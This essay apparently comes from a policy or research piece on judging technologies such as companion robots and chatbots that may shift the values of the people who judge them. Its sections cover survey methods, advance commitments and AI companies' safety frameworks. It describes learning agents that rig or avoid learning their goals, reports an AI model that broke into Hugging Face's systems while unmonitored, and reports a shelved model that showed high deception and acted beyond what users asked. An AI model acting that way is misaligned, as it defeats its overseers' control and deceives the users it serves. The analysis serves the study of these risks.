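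Real answers would be less clear, because several causes can operate at once and noise could hide a small difference. The regulator would therefore need several versions of each town. It should also measure the real outcome directly, for example by counting how often people meet, and then look up how the original sample judged the most similar scenario.

### The then-test

The most common method in medicine, the then-test, works even if nobody recorded any scenarios. People rate their present state, then re-rate their earlier state by their present standard. Suppose residents rated their loneliness at 6 out of 10 before the robots arrived and at 4 three years later, which looks like an improvement of 2 points. When the regulator asks them to re-rate their earlier loneliness by their present standard, they answer 3, so by that standard their loneliness has risen by 1 point.

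The residents' earlier loneliness was rated 6 at the time and is rated 3 now, so the standard has moved by 3 points. By the present standard, their loneliness has risen from 3 to 4, although the original ratings of 6 and then 4 suggested that it had fallen.

A trigger requires the opposite conversion, from today's ratings to the old scale, because its threshold uses the old standard. If the standard has moved by 3 points along the whole scale, a rating of 4 today corresponds to 4 + 3 = 7 on the old scale. A rule to halt sales when loneliness reaches 6.5 should then take effect, even though people now report only 4.

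This depends on people remembering their earlier state and using the same standard for both later ratings. Taminiau-Bloem, Schwartz and colleagues (2015), in *Using a retrospective pretest instead of a conventional pretest is replacing biases*, tested these assumptions by having 24 cancer patients think aloud as they answered questions before and after radiotherapy, typically about six weeks apart. In 102 of 162 cases, patients answering the then-test referred to a different period from the one they had used before, described their earlier condition differently, or both.

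The patients also changed their standard of comparison 83 times between the present rating and the then-test, which they completed in the same session, and 70 times between the original and present ratings. Some of these changes may be harmless. For example, one woman compared her present life with her life before cancer, and then compared her earlier life with the present. Taminiau-Bloem and colleagues counted this as a change of standard but acknowledged that it is arguably what patients are supposed to do in a then-test.

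Other patients wanted to be consistent, like the 78-year-old man who stuck with the 5 he had just given. Some seemed to infer their earlier condition from their present one and a belief about how it must have changed. This would be a serious problem for a pause trigger. A robot owner who believes that the robot cured their loneliness may conclude that they must have been very lonely before, and rate their past loneliness at 8. The then-test would show an improvement that never happened.

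### How large the shifts are

Sawatzky, Sajobi and colleagues (2023), in *Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures*, collected 150 studies that looked for response shift in patients, and 87% of the studies found at least one. But most studies tested many questions, and researchers detected only 16% of the 4,868 possible shifts. Recalibration was typically between 0.2 and 0.3 standard deviations, and the typical size of reprioritisation and reconceptualisation was rarely above 0.15.

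Even these figures probably overstate the usual shift. Researchers had detected a shift in almost half of the 1,130 cases for which Sawatzky and colleagues could determine a size, so those cases were not typical. Detection rates also varied by method. Then-tests detected recalibration in 39% of attempts, compared with 16% for a statistical method that does not rely on memory. Patients' faulty memories may account for part of this gap, though the studies also differed in other ways.

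Small shifts can still decide a close vote. Suppose half of the public would vote to halt sales and people's verdicts follow a bell curve. A shift of 0.2 standard deviations towards leniency would reduce that share to 42%, and a shift of 0.3 to 38%. These sizes come from research on illness, however, and nobody knows whether ten years with a companion robot would change people more or less than chemotherapy does.

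### Anchoring vignettes

An anchoring vignette is a short description of a fictional person, whom survey respondents rate on the same scale they use for themselves. King, Murray and colleagues developed the method to compare people who use a scale differently, in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (2004). They asked 430 people in China and 551 in Mexico how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them. The Chinese respondents reported more say than the Mexicans, although Mexican voters had recently removed their ruling party in a free election and Chinese citizens could not do the same.

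The respondents also rated five fictional people who lacked clean drinking water. These ranged from Alison, whose neighbours support an opposition candidate who has promised to help and is likely to win, to Moses, who cannot vote, thinks nobody in government cares and suffers in silence. Forty percent of the Chinese respondents rated their own say below Moses's. The Chinese respondents had reported more say than the Mexicans because they needed less influence to call it "some" or "a lot".

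King and colleagues corrected for this by using where people placed themselves among the fictional cases instead of the words they chose. A conventional analysis had put the Chinese respondents 0.67 standard deviations above the Mexican respondents, and the corrected one put them 0.36 below. A separate survey included an eye test as an independent check. Chinese and Slovak respondents reported similar eyesight, but the Chinese respondents did considerably worse on the test, and the correction moved the comparison in the right direction.

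The same method can compare one population at two dates. Let *y* be a judge's rating of a real data leak, and let *z*₁ and *z*₂ be the same judge's ratings of a minor and a major fictional leak. The position of the real leak between the fictional ones is

(*y* − *z*₁) / (*z*₂ − *z*₁).

Before exposure, a judge rates a fictional minor leak at 2, a fictional major leak at 8 and a real leak at 5. The real leak's position between the two fictional ones is (5 − 2) / (8 − 2) = 0.5. Ten years later, the judge rates the same fictional leaks at 1 and 5 and a new real leak at 3, so its position is (3 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 0.5. The new leak is as bad as the old one, although the judge rated it 3 instead of 5. A regulator could therefore write the threshold as a position between two fixed cases instead of a number on a scale.

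This works only if people apply the scale to fictional and real cases in the same way, and if everyone understands the fictional cases alike. The second assumption failed when King and colleagues tried describing a healthy person as someone who can run 20 kilometres. Some respondents in sub-Saharan Africa thought anyone who would consider running so far must be peculiar, and judged the runner less healthy. *Use of anchoring vignettes to evaluate health reporting behavior* tested both assumptions among older people in eight countries and found that they failed between countries. People within the same country understood the cases alike in some countries but not in others.

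That is encouraging for a regulator who compares one country with itself, but exposure could also change how people understand the vignettes. If people come to count a robot as a friend, they will read a description of a man with "no friends except his robot" differently. The vignettes would then fail to show the change they were meant to detect.

No single method is best, as Sébille and colleagues concluded after comparing eleven of them. The methods differ, among other things, in which kinds of shift they can detect:

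| Method | Recalibration | Reprioritisation | Reconceptualisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Then-test | yes | no | no |
| Vignettes about a single quality | yes | no | no |
| Repeated ratings of whole health states | no | yes | no |
| Dividing 100 points among areas of life | no | yes | yes |
| Interviews | yes | yes | yes |
| Structural equation models | yes | yes | yes |

The models in the last row use only ordinary questionnaires from two dates. They estimate an overall quality, such as wellbeing, from many answers and check whether each answer relates to it as before. If people with the same wellbeing now report less fatigue, they have probably recalibrated their answers to the fatigue question. If fatigue has become less closely tied to wellbeing, its importance has fallen, and if the tie has disappeared, people may no longer regard fatigue as part of wellbeing. These models assume that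 only a minority of the questions have shifted, so they could fail to detect the effect of a technology that changed people's view of everything.

### Where a baseline falls short

A survey can record people's judgments only on the effects its designers thought to include. A 1990 survey about mobile phones could have covered the price and the noise on trains, but would probably have left out the duty to be reachable. Respondents could have judged an employer who expects answers at ten in the evening without knowing anything about phones, but only if someone had thought to ask. Early users of a prototype can suggest effects to include. A regulator can use the weights people gave to familiar losses to estimate their verdicts on new combinations of those losses, but not on a kind of loss missing from the survey.

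Even when a survey question is well chosen, people answering it before exposure are making a forecast, as they were in the surveys before Stockholm's congestion charge trial. Comparing later answers with this baseline can show that people changed their minds, but not whether they were right to change them.

Baselines also become harder to use over time. After twenty years, some of the original respondents have died and the values of the rest have drifted naturally, so re-interviewing the survivors measures the effects of drift and exposure together. The meaning of the questions changes too. "Seeing a friend" once meant being in the same room, but many people would now include a video call. Later readers can check what respondents meant by using the definitions they gave at the start.

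A baseline for AI chatbots would come late because much of the public has already used them. Kim (2026) argues in *Can an AI Evaluate a Mind It Has Already Helped Change?* that a new questionnaire does not provide an unexposed baseline after someone has spent weeks interpreting themselves with an AI's help. A survey today could still detect further change and serve as a proper baseline for products that differ enough from chatbots. But to learn what people thought before chatbots, a regulator would have to find old surveys that asked suitable questions, or find a substitute for the missing answers.

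### Language models that stop at a date

One possible substitute is a language model trained only on text from before a cut-off date. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford released one with a cut-off at the end of 1930 (*Introducing talkie*, 2026), trained on text that included books, newspapers, patents and court cases. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) lists several others, with cut-offs as early as 1875.

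The most relevant models for judging chatbots are much more recent. In *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, Malamud, Kelly and colleagues (2026) trained a model for each month from 2013 to 2024, using only web text available by that date. The October 2022 model, from just before ChatGPT's release, reflects what people wrote when few had used a chatbot. A regulator could describe today's companion chatbots to it and ask how harmful their effects seem.

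The answer would be of little use unless the model's judgments match those of people at the time. In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested models with 866 questions based on texts from 1831 to 1930. Some questions called for a passage that a particular kind of writer might have written, such as an Indian nationalist historian in 1922. Given several possible answers to these questions, talkie gave the highest probability to an authentic one 25% of the time, compared with 14% for a model of the same size trained on modern web text. Historical training therefore helps, but talkie was still wrong on most of these questions.

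When models had to write their own answers, the historical models did worse than commercial ones, and none represented the past fully convincingly. Instructing or retraining a modern model does not easily solve this problem. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) found that modern models fine-tuned on old texts could fool an automated judge, but human readers could still tell their output from authentic writing.

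Historical models also invent facts. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes models trained on Polish text from before 1918. Given a period phrase about Jews in Galicia, a smaller model produced an antisemitic stereotype, while a larger one imitated a demographic report and made up population figures that contradicted each other. The stereotype accurately reflects the period's writing and shows why an old standard may deserve to be overruled. A panel could easily mistake the invented figures for evidence.

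Vintage LLMs learn from published writing, and most people in the past published nothing. They also blend texts from many years. Digital Humanities Now's *Are “Vintage LLMs” the start of a new humanistic field?* (2026) explains that talkie's texts extend up to 1930 and don't all come from that year. A vote on a pause depends on how opinions are spread across a population, and a model that blends those opinions together cannot show this.

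Underwood and colleagues compared models with period texts, not with opinion polls. A better test for a regulator would be to keep 2015 polls out of the training text and check whether the model for that year predicts their results, including the minority views. Passing would justify using the model as a rough guide to questions like those in the polls, but would not show that it can predict how people would react to something new. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, talkie describes a second world war as unlikely and 2026 as a world of steamships and railways.

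### Preserved minds

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman discuss a far more faithful stand-in in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). If scientists could one day copy a whole human brain into a computer, an institution could store the copy and ask it about choices that arise centuries later. Writing can't answer new questions this way. They note that nobody can determine what the people who wrote the Bible would have thought about moral dilemmas created by new technology, because they did not record enough of their views.

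They also consider how to stop a stored mind from drifting. For each important decision, the institution would start a fresh copy of the original and tell it only what it needs to know to judge the case. To make the verdict depend less on how a copy is briefed, the institution could brief several copies in different ways, let some advise on how to brief the others, and have them all discuss the answer. It could also take a majority vote to reduce errors from random changes of mind. If each of five copies had an independent 20% chance of drifting to the wrong verdict, the majority would be wrong only about 6% of the time. But voting doesn't protect against a misleading briefing that sways all the copies the same way.

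They aimed to show that extremely stable institutions are feasible, not to recommend them, and they warn that such stability could entrench badly chosen values. Brain copies don't exist. If they did, they could well be people, and probably no one should wake them for one decision and then erase what they had learned.

A perfect copy of a person would start with that person's values, so it would judge much more faithfully than any language model trained on old text. It would still have to learn about the technology, and learning might change its values. A copy that has only read about companion robots may not understand what they mean to a lonely person, but living with one for a year would expose it to the technology's influence.

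However, copies would allow an experiment that is impossible with living people. The institution could give one copy the bare facts, let another hear from users and critics, and let a third live with the robot. All three would start with identical values, so any difference in their verdicts would come from what they experienced afterwards. If the facts alone changed the verdict, that would look like learning. If only the copy that lived with the robot changed its verdict, the panel would still have to find out whether it had understood something the others missed or had merely become attached to the robot.

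Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman also suggest a version without brain copies, in which an advanced AI would learn an institution's values by discussing many borderline cases with the people who set it up. A regulator could already do something similar with human interviewers. Before a launch, the interviewers could spend a day with each of a few hundred people, vary the scenarios until each person changes their verdict, and record which detail changed it. Later judges could use these records to work out what those people might have said about a case nobody had foreseen.

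## Committing to a judgment in advance

Interview records can show later judges what people thought before a technology arrived, but those judges don't have to follow them. Suppose people in 2026 would have halted sales of a companion robot once fewer than half of adults saw a friend each week. A panel in 2036 could object that people in 2026 didn't know what living with a robot was like. Under a committed judgment, the people of 2026 decide how much harm is too much, and sales stop if that much harm occurs, even if the later panel raises this objection or finds the harm tolerable.

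A baseline and a commitment can use the same survey. To depart from the earlier view, a panel with a baseline only has to explain why, while a panel bound by a commitment has to change a rule.

### The parts of a commitment

A regulator might write, "If fewer than half of adults see a friend in a given week, the company must stop selling the robot." This rule sets a condition and a threshold, but it doesn't settle who interprets the words, who may amend the rule or what happens if nobody acts. Exposure to the robot could weaken the rule through any of these gaps.

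Interpretation is the least visible gap. A later panel could decide that a video call counts as seeing someone, or that a robot counts as a friend. The rule's text would stay the same, but it would no longer trigger a pause, much as the concept of brain death changed which patients counted as living. The regulator can reduce this risk by attaching definitions (a friend is a human being, and a visit takes place in one room and lasts at least half an hour) and a list of borderline cases it has already decided. It could also have a court interpret the rule instead of the panel, although living among robots could change the judges' views too.

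Amendment matters even more. If the panel can repeal the rule by an ordinary vote, the rule hardly binds it.

The default decides what happens when people disagree or do nothing. Suppose a panel has nine members and needs five votes to act. Four want to stop sales, four want to continue and one is ill. The robot stays on the market if sales continue unless the panel votes to stop them, but comes off the market if the panel must vote to renew sales. A renewal rule protects against deadlock and neglect, but not against a panel whose members have all grown fond of robots, since they would vote to renew.

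A regulator also needs a default for missing evidence. If only a bad survey result can stop sales, the robot stays on sale for as long as nobody runs the survey. The rule could treat a missing survey as a bad one. People can neglect to collect evidence without planning to evade a rule. In 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model because it underestimated what the model could do.

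### Counting instead of judging

The regulator could instead write "stop if the robot causes a serious loss of autonomy". This rule is closer to what many people fear, but somebody has to decide what autonomy is and when its loss is serious. A panel whose members ask a robot what to eat, what to wear and whom to call may think such advice leaves their autonomy intact. A numerical threshold such as 50% does not depend on the panel's opinion, so it can be applied the same way in any year.

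But the regulator may be counting the wrong thing. Suppose friends spent six hours a week together before the robot, and the trigger halts sales if that falls below four. Ten years later they still spend five hours together, but they bring their robots and talk to them half the time. They now have only two and a half hours of each other's company, yet sales continue. The trigger could also halt sales of a harmless product if a bad flu season kept people at home. And a company that knows the measure can game it, for example by sponsoring clubs where robot owners meet for half an hour a week.

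OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its main set of rules for dangerous models, defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Its later *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements, includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. A reader in 2046 could apply these numbers without sharing any of today's values. But a chatbot that slowly replaced people's friends might cause no deaths or property damage, so neither definition would cover it.

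A pause trigger could copy the fixed baselines in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI compares the help a model gives to would-be makers of biological weapons with the tools available in 2021, and it measures the speed of AI research against 2024. Fixed baselines stop judges from getting used to each new model and asking only how much the next one adds. Without them, a gradual loss could escape notice. If visits between friends fell by 3% a year, no single year would look alarming, but after ten years people would see their friends about 26% less often.

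A regulator can also use both kinds of condition and let either one stop sales. The count would protect against a change in the judges' values, and the judged condition would cover harms that nobody thought to count.

### Choosing which parent to ask

If a product changes the standards people use to judge it, the company that makes it can gain by steering that change. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyses the same incentive in an AI agent that learns what its goal should be while acting on what it has learned so far. If the agent can influence what it learns, it may steer itself towards a goal that is easy to achieve.

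The main example is a child who can't decide whether to become a banker or a doctor. The child asks one parent, and the parent's answer decides the career. Banking offers easier rewards, so a child with the banker's goal gets 10 points and a child with the doctor's goal gets 1.

Suppose the child already knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". The child asks the mother and gets the easier goal. The child learns nothing by asking, because choosing the parent was the same as choosing the career. Armstrong and colleagues call such a process riggable, meaning that the agent's behaviour changes which goal it can expect to have.

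To state this exactly, let *h* be a complete history of what the agent does and observes, and *P*(*R* | *h*) the probability that the process settles on the reward function *R* after that history. The expected reward function is

*e*(*h*) = Σ_*R* *P*(*R* | *h*) × *R*.

The process is unriggable if the average Σ_*h* *P*(*h* | π) × *e*(*h*) is the same for every policy π the agent could follow, whatever has happened so far. In the example, the average is the banker's reward function if the child asks the mother and the doctor's if the child asks the father, so the process is riggable.

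Now suppose the child thinks all four combinations of the parents' answers are equally likely. Whichever parent the child asks, the chance of each career is one half, so the process is unriggable. But it is still influenceable, because when the parents disagree, the choice of which parent to ask decides which career the child takes up.

An uninfluenceable process depends only on facts that the agent cannot change. There must be a fixed rule *P*(*R* | μ) that gives the probability of each goal in each possible world μ, and the agent's observations can only help it find out which world it is in:

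*P*(*R* | *h*) = Σ_μ *P*(*R* | μ) × *P*(μ | *h*).

This holds if the child knows that the parents agree but not what they agree on.

| What the child knows | Result of asking the mother | Result of asking the father | The process is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | banker | doctor | riggable |
| All four pairs of answers are equally likely | even chance of each | even chance of each | unriggable but influenceable |
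| The parents agree, on either career with equal chance | even chance of each | even chance of each | uninfluenceable |

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable process can still go badly wrong. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent earns a point if it wins. Before the toss, it can choose to earn the point if its opponent wins instead. White and black remain equally likely to be the side it wants to win, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will switch, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

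Riggable processes are worse because an agent may accept a loss by every standard it could adopt. If asking the mother loses the child one point whichever career follows, the child still asks her, because that yields 10 − 1 = 9 points and asking the father yields only 1. Asking the father would have been worth 10 instead of 9 by the banker's standard, and 1 instead of 0 by the doctor's. Similarly, a company could pay for a campaign that makes its product worse by both the old values and the new ones, if the campaign makes the judges lenient enough.

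An agent may also avoid asking. Armstrong and colleagues simulated the child as a robot on a small grid, with money in one square, a stethoscope in another and a penalty of 0.1 points per move. When both parents would have said "doctor", the robot learned to ask neither. Until it asked, it counted the two goals as equally likely, so it went straight to the money and credited itself with 4.9 points. It would have scored −0.1 if judged on the goal of becoming a doctor. A company that expects a bad survey result has the same reason not to run the survey.

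### The envelope

Armstrong and colleagues' remedy is to tie the goal to something the agent can't affect. They illustrate it with three instructions about an envelope. If people tell an agent to maximise the reward written in the envelope an hour ago, it can't change the goal. If they name the reward that will be in the envelope in an hour, the agent can write its own. The third instruction is to maximise the reward that would have been there in an hour if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still write a message, but it learns nothing from that about what the envelope would have contained if it had stayed off.

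A judgment committed to in advance records what people thought before the technology could change their values, while a survey of exposed people records what they think afterward. An unexposed control group can be used to estimate what the exposed people would think now if they had never been exposed.

In general, the designer picks a default policy π₀ and asks what the agent would have learned by following it:

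*P*(*R* | μ) = Σ_*h* *P*(*h* | π₀, μ) × *P*(*R* | *h*).

In the simulations, the default was to walk to the mother, so her answer was correct by definition. When all four pairs of answers were equally likely, the ordinary robot asked the father because he stood closer. It credited itself with 5.2 points on average but earned 2.45 by the mother's standard, while the corrected robot earned 5.0. The designers chose the mother as the standard, so the correction does not show that she gives better career advice. A commitment likewise protects a standard from manipulation whether or not the standard is good. If people's values had already changed when they wrote the commitment, it locks in the changed values.

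Armstrong and colleagues warn that if people can modify a learning process while it runs, it "will almost certainly be riggable". Designers therefore have to settle a great deal rigorously beforehand, including what counts as "asking" and as a "parent". The warning applies directly to pause triggers, because any procedure for amending a trigger is a way to modify it while it runs. Removing the procedure would prevent this, but it would also preserve every mistake in the original trigger.

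They leave open whether there are compromises that are "almost unriggable" and still easy to modify. Their agent can predict exactly how its actions will affect what it learns, and it exploits every advantage. Real companies can't do this, so a regulator may not need a perfect barrier. Eight weeks of covert persuasion by a chatbot barely moved voters' opinions of basic income, and an imperfect barrier may be enough against influence that weak.

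### Margo and her earlier self

The need to prevent manipulation does not explain why the earlier judges should have authority over the later ones. A close parallel in medical ethics is the advance directive, a document in which people say how doctors should treat them if they can no longer decide for themselves.

The standard case is Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom Andrew Firlik met as a medical student and described in 1991. She enjoyed painting, peanut butter and jelly sandwiches, and mystery novels, although her place in the book seemed to jump at random. Firlik thought she was one of the happiest people he had known. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagined that Margo, while healthy, had signed a directive refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness if she developed dementia. If she now catches pneumonia, should her doctors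 treat it?

Dworkin thought Margo's directive should be respected. He distinguished experiential interests, such as pleasure and comfort, from critical interests, which concern what makes a person's life as a whole a good one. Margo still has pleasures, but he thought she can no longer form an opinion about her life as a whole, so the opinion she formed earlier should govern.

The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser defended the present Margo's interests in a 1995 reply to Dworkin. She argued that the present Margo is the one who will live or die, and gains nothing from loyalty to a conviction she no longer understands. Dresser added that healthy people know little about life with dementia and may dread it more than they should. She also doubted that most people care as much as Dworkin supposed about giving their lives a coherent shape.

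Her point about ignorance applies almost unchanged to a pause trigger, because people who write one before exposure are judging a life they haven't lived. Dworkin's argument is harder to transfer. He gave priority to Margo's earlier wishes because dementia had destroyed her ability to judge, and he did not think a directive bound people who could still decide. His example was a Jehovah's Witness who has refused blood transfusions in writing. Dworkin thought doctors should give the man blood if he asks for it with a clear mind, but should follow the written refusal if he asks while deranged.

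People who have lived with a companion robot for ten years do not have dementia, so on Dworkin's view their latest verdict should count unless exposure has damaged their ability to judge. His argument therefore supports a commitment to disregard verdicts that rest on deception or dependence, but gives much less support for disregarding people who have thought about the robot and changed their minds. In 1999 the philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska narrowed the argument further. She held that many people with Alzheimer's can still value things, even if they have lost their view of life as a whole, and that others should respect those values. If she is right, a regulator could ignore judges on these grounds only if they were very badly affected.

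A directive also binds only the person who signs it, while a pause trigger binds everyone, including people born after the regulator wrote it.

### Binding other people

Political theorists have long compared constitutions to the story of Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Jon Elster developed the idea of binding oneself in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). It can be rational to restrict your later choices if you expect your judgment to fail for a time, and a nation may seem to do the same when it bars an ordinary majority from making some decisions.

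In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), Elster became much more sceptical of this comparison. Constitutions often let one group bind another, and people tend to write them during crises, when their own passions run high. A pause trigger fits the story even less well, because Ulysses knew what the Sirens would do to him and that it would pass once the ship had sailed by, while a regulator knows neither about a new technology.

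An old objection to such rules is that the dead should not govern the living. Thomas Jefferson raised it in a 1789 letter to James Madison. Using mortality tables, he calculated that half of the adults alive at any time would be dead in about 19 years, and concluded that no constitution or law should last longer than that without renewal. Madison answered that expiring laws would make government unstable, and that later generations inherit benefits as well as burdens from earlier ones.

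The legal theorist Stephen Holmes added in 1988 that some constraints make later choices possible. A generation that inherits regular elections can decide more for itself than one that must first invent a way to decide. This reply suits a pause trigger well, because having no rule doesn't leave later people free either. If a technology spreads until nobody can live without it, earlier people have made the choice for their descendants without a vote. But a ban that outlasts everyone who wanted it would be fully open to Jefferson's objection. A commitment is easiest to defend when it forces a temporary stop that later people can reverse.

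### What AI companies did with their commitments

The history of AI companies' written commitments on persuasion shows how little a rule protects people when the company that wrote it can change it. In December 2023, OpenAI made persuasion one of four risk categories it would track, each rated from low to critical. A model rated critical for persuasion could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. OpenAI would release a model only if it scored medium or lower after safeguards.

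In April 2025 OpenAI dropped the persuasion category from its Preparedness Framework. Its recent models had already reached medium risk in that category, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025), so a rating one level higher would have blocked a release. The timing does not prove bad faith. OpenAI said that persuasion did not meet its criteria for severe harm and needed society-wide solutions. It also kept its ban on using its products to manipulate political views, and continued to study how its models affect users' emotional wellbeing. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found OpenAI's argument unconvincing in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*.

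Under the 2025 criteria, a harm must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI did not say which criterion persuasion failed to meet. But the last criterion would exclude most changes in values, because they are gradual, and by the time anyone could show that a change was irreversible, it would be too late to prevent it.

OpenAI returned manipulation to its rules in May 2026 with the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is partly meant to meet the European code of practice. OpenAI now lists manipulation beside cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. It describes three tiers of capability for each of the other three risks but none for manipulation, so the current rules set no threshold for it. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and prefers monitoring models after release to testing them beforehand.

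Google has a threshold for manipulation, but it calls its approach exploratory and warns that the threshold may change substantially. It also sets "alert thresholds" slightly below its main ones to give early warning. If a model reaches an alert threshold but Google finds the risk acceptable and the main threshold still distant, its response may include updating the alert threshold. This is reasonable, because a warning that comes far too early is useless, but it also lets the people responding to an alert change the threshold that triggered it.

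Both companies treat slow harm as less urgent. Google cites the slower harm from manipulation, and society's ability to defend itself, as reasons against costlier security. This makes sense for a stolen model, because people have time to respond. But when a technology changes the values of the people judging it, slow harm is harder to deal with than fast harm, because their standards have time to change too.

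Neither company needs outside consent to amend its rules. At OpenAI, several senior officers and an internal safety group may propose changes to the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and the legal department runs the process. Material changes go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of its Irish subsidiary for oversight. OpenAI publishes these changes within 30 days of the update, so the public may learn of a change only after it has happened. Google reviews its framework at least once a year, and its own governance bodies review the new version. It has published four versions in 23 months, and *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* notes that the latest is the only one without a press release.

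OpenAI also included an exception in its 2025 rules. If a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, but only if it says so publicly, does not meaningfully increase the overall risk and stays more protective than the rival. An exception with conditions fixed in advance is better than one invented under pressure. Still, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the 2025 rules are a weak commitment because they do not specify how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work.

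Those rules, which required OpenAI to halt further development of any model with critical hacking abilities until it had specified adequate safeguards, were tested in August 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out such abilities in Astra, a model it was preparing. The company treated this doubt as a reason to act. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that it had paused one kind of training for two weeks and was keeping its largest planned training run on hold.

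OpenAI was also rewriting the framework. It had said in 2025 that it expected to update the rules before any model reached the critical level, and it described the rewrite as part of a general tightening. But the same company judged whether the condition for a pause was met, carried out the pause and rewrote the rule, all within weeks. It would have followed the same procedure if its standards had loosened instead.

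In late September, OpenAI shelved its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, shortly before a planned October release. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what users had asked without checking with them. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) calls the decision a delay. Either way, the company held to a standard even though this was expensive, which is good evidence that standards that rely on judgment can survive commercial pressure.

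This example is weaker evidence about judges whose values have changed. OpenAI's head of safety systems referred to "the bar", which is not a number that outsiders could check again in ten years. The standard also concerned how the model behaved, not how it affected what people value.

### Who may change the rule

If a company can amend its own commitment at will, the commitment lasts only as long as the company agrees with it. A public regulator could make amendment harder in several ways, which differ in how well they prevent changes by judges whose values the technology has altered and in how much they let people learn.

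A delay works best against temporary changes, such as the short-lived shift in values after a conversation with a chatbot. Sweden, for example, delays constitutional amendments by requiring two identical votes in parliament with a general election between them. If the change is lasting, a delay only postpones the result by its own length. In the friendship example, the judges stop supporting a pause when their weight on friendship drops below two thirds. If that weight starts at 0.8 and falls by 0.04 a year, they stop after three years and four months. A two-year delay would postpone repeal until five years and four months, and the robots would have spread further by then.

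A supermajority requirement protects a rule against lasting shifts in opinion if the shifts are moderate. Suppose 45% of voters would have repealed the rule before exposure, and opinions follow a bell curve. A shift of 0.3 standard deviations towards leniency would raise that share to 57%, which is enough for a simple majority, but reaching two thirds would take a shift of about 0.56. The requirement blocks changes that come from learning just as effectively, because it doesn't depend on why people changed their minds. In Stockholm, support for the congestion charge did not reach two thirds until the 2010 survey, when people had lived with it for years. If reintroducing the charge had required that much support, the city might never have done so.

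Requiring the consent of unexposed people directly addresses the problem that exposure can change people's values. Ulysses's crew had orders to tighten his ropes if he begged for release, and the wax in their ears kept the Sirens from affecting them. Similarly, if people who have never lived with robots look at the evidence and agree that the old threshold was too strict, exposure cannot explain their agreement. But the wax also kept the crew from learning anything from the song. Unexposed people have a similar limitation, because they can learn from a new study of loneliness but not from living with a robot.

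| Rule for relaxing a trigger | Passing change in judges | Lasting change in judges | Learning from new facts | Learning from use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority, at once | no protection | no protection | easy | easy |
| Two-year delay | good protection | postpones repeal | slow | slow |
| Two-thirds majority | good if the change is moderate | good if the change is moderate | needs broad agreement | needs broad agreement |
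| Consent of unexposed people | strong protection | strong protection | possible | mostly blocked |
| Expiry after 19 years | strong until expiry | strong until expiry | blocked until expiry | blocked until expiry |

The last row shows Jefferson's proposal applied to a trigger that nobody can amend for 19 years. The rule is fully protected until then, but nearly all the people who judge it afterward have grown used to the technology.

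The best basis for relaxing a trigger on factual grounds is the consent of unexposed people, because little besides new evidence is likely to change their minds. When the argument for relaxing it comes from experience, the regulator could allow a limited trial and fix the measures of success before it starts. The rule should also name a substitute for when no unexposed people remain, such as two votes several years apart, each requiring a two-thirds majority. That would be weaker than consent from unexposed people, but better than letting exposed judges choose the substitute.

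Tightening a rule needs different treatment from relaxing one. OpenAI's changes of August 2026 came within days of new evidence, and a two-year delay would have made them useless. But exposure can also make judges too strict, so a panel that can tighten a rule immediately could stop harmless products. The regulator could let the panel tighten a rule immediately for one year, then restore the old threshold unless the change passes the same test as a relaxation.

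## Comparing with people who have not been exposed

A rule that lets unexposed people veto changes to a trigger works only while such people exist. Even without any power, they are useful as a control group. Comparing today's verdicts with a pre-exposure baseline shows how far people have moved, but some of that movement might have happened without the technology. The change in unexposed people's verdicts over the same period shows how much.

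### The difference calculation

Suppose the regulator in the robot example describes a town where people have lost many friendships and a little convenience. Two groups rate the harm before the launch, and both give it 6.8. One group then lives among robots for ten years while the other does not. When they rate the same description again, the exposed group gives it 4.4 and the unexposed group 6.5. The technology's share of the change is

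(4.4 − 6.8) − (6.5 − 6.8) = −2.4 + 0.3 = −2.1.

A regulator with only a baseline would have attributed all 2.4 points to the robots, but 0.3 of them are natural drift. Economists call this method difference in differences. The groups don't have to start with the same score. If the unexposed group had begun at 7.4 and ended at 7.1, the estimate would still be −2.1.

The calculation also estimates what the exposed group would have said without the robots, which is 6.8 − 0.3 = 6.5. A trigger with a threshold of 6 fires at 6.5 but not at the group's actual 4.4.

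All of this assumes that both groups would have drifted equally without the robots. Nobody can observe this directly, but the regulator can check whether the groups moved together before the launch, which is another reason to run the survey more than once beforehand. If verdicts in the robot towns were already falling 0.1 points a year faster than elsewhere, that trend would explain 1 of the 2.1 points after ten years.

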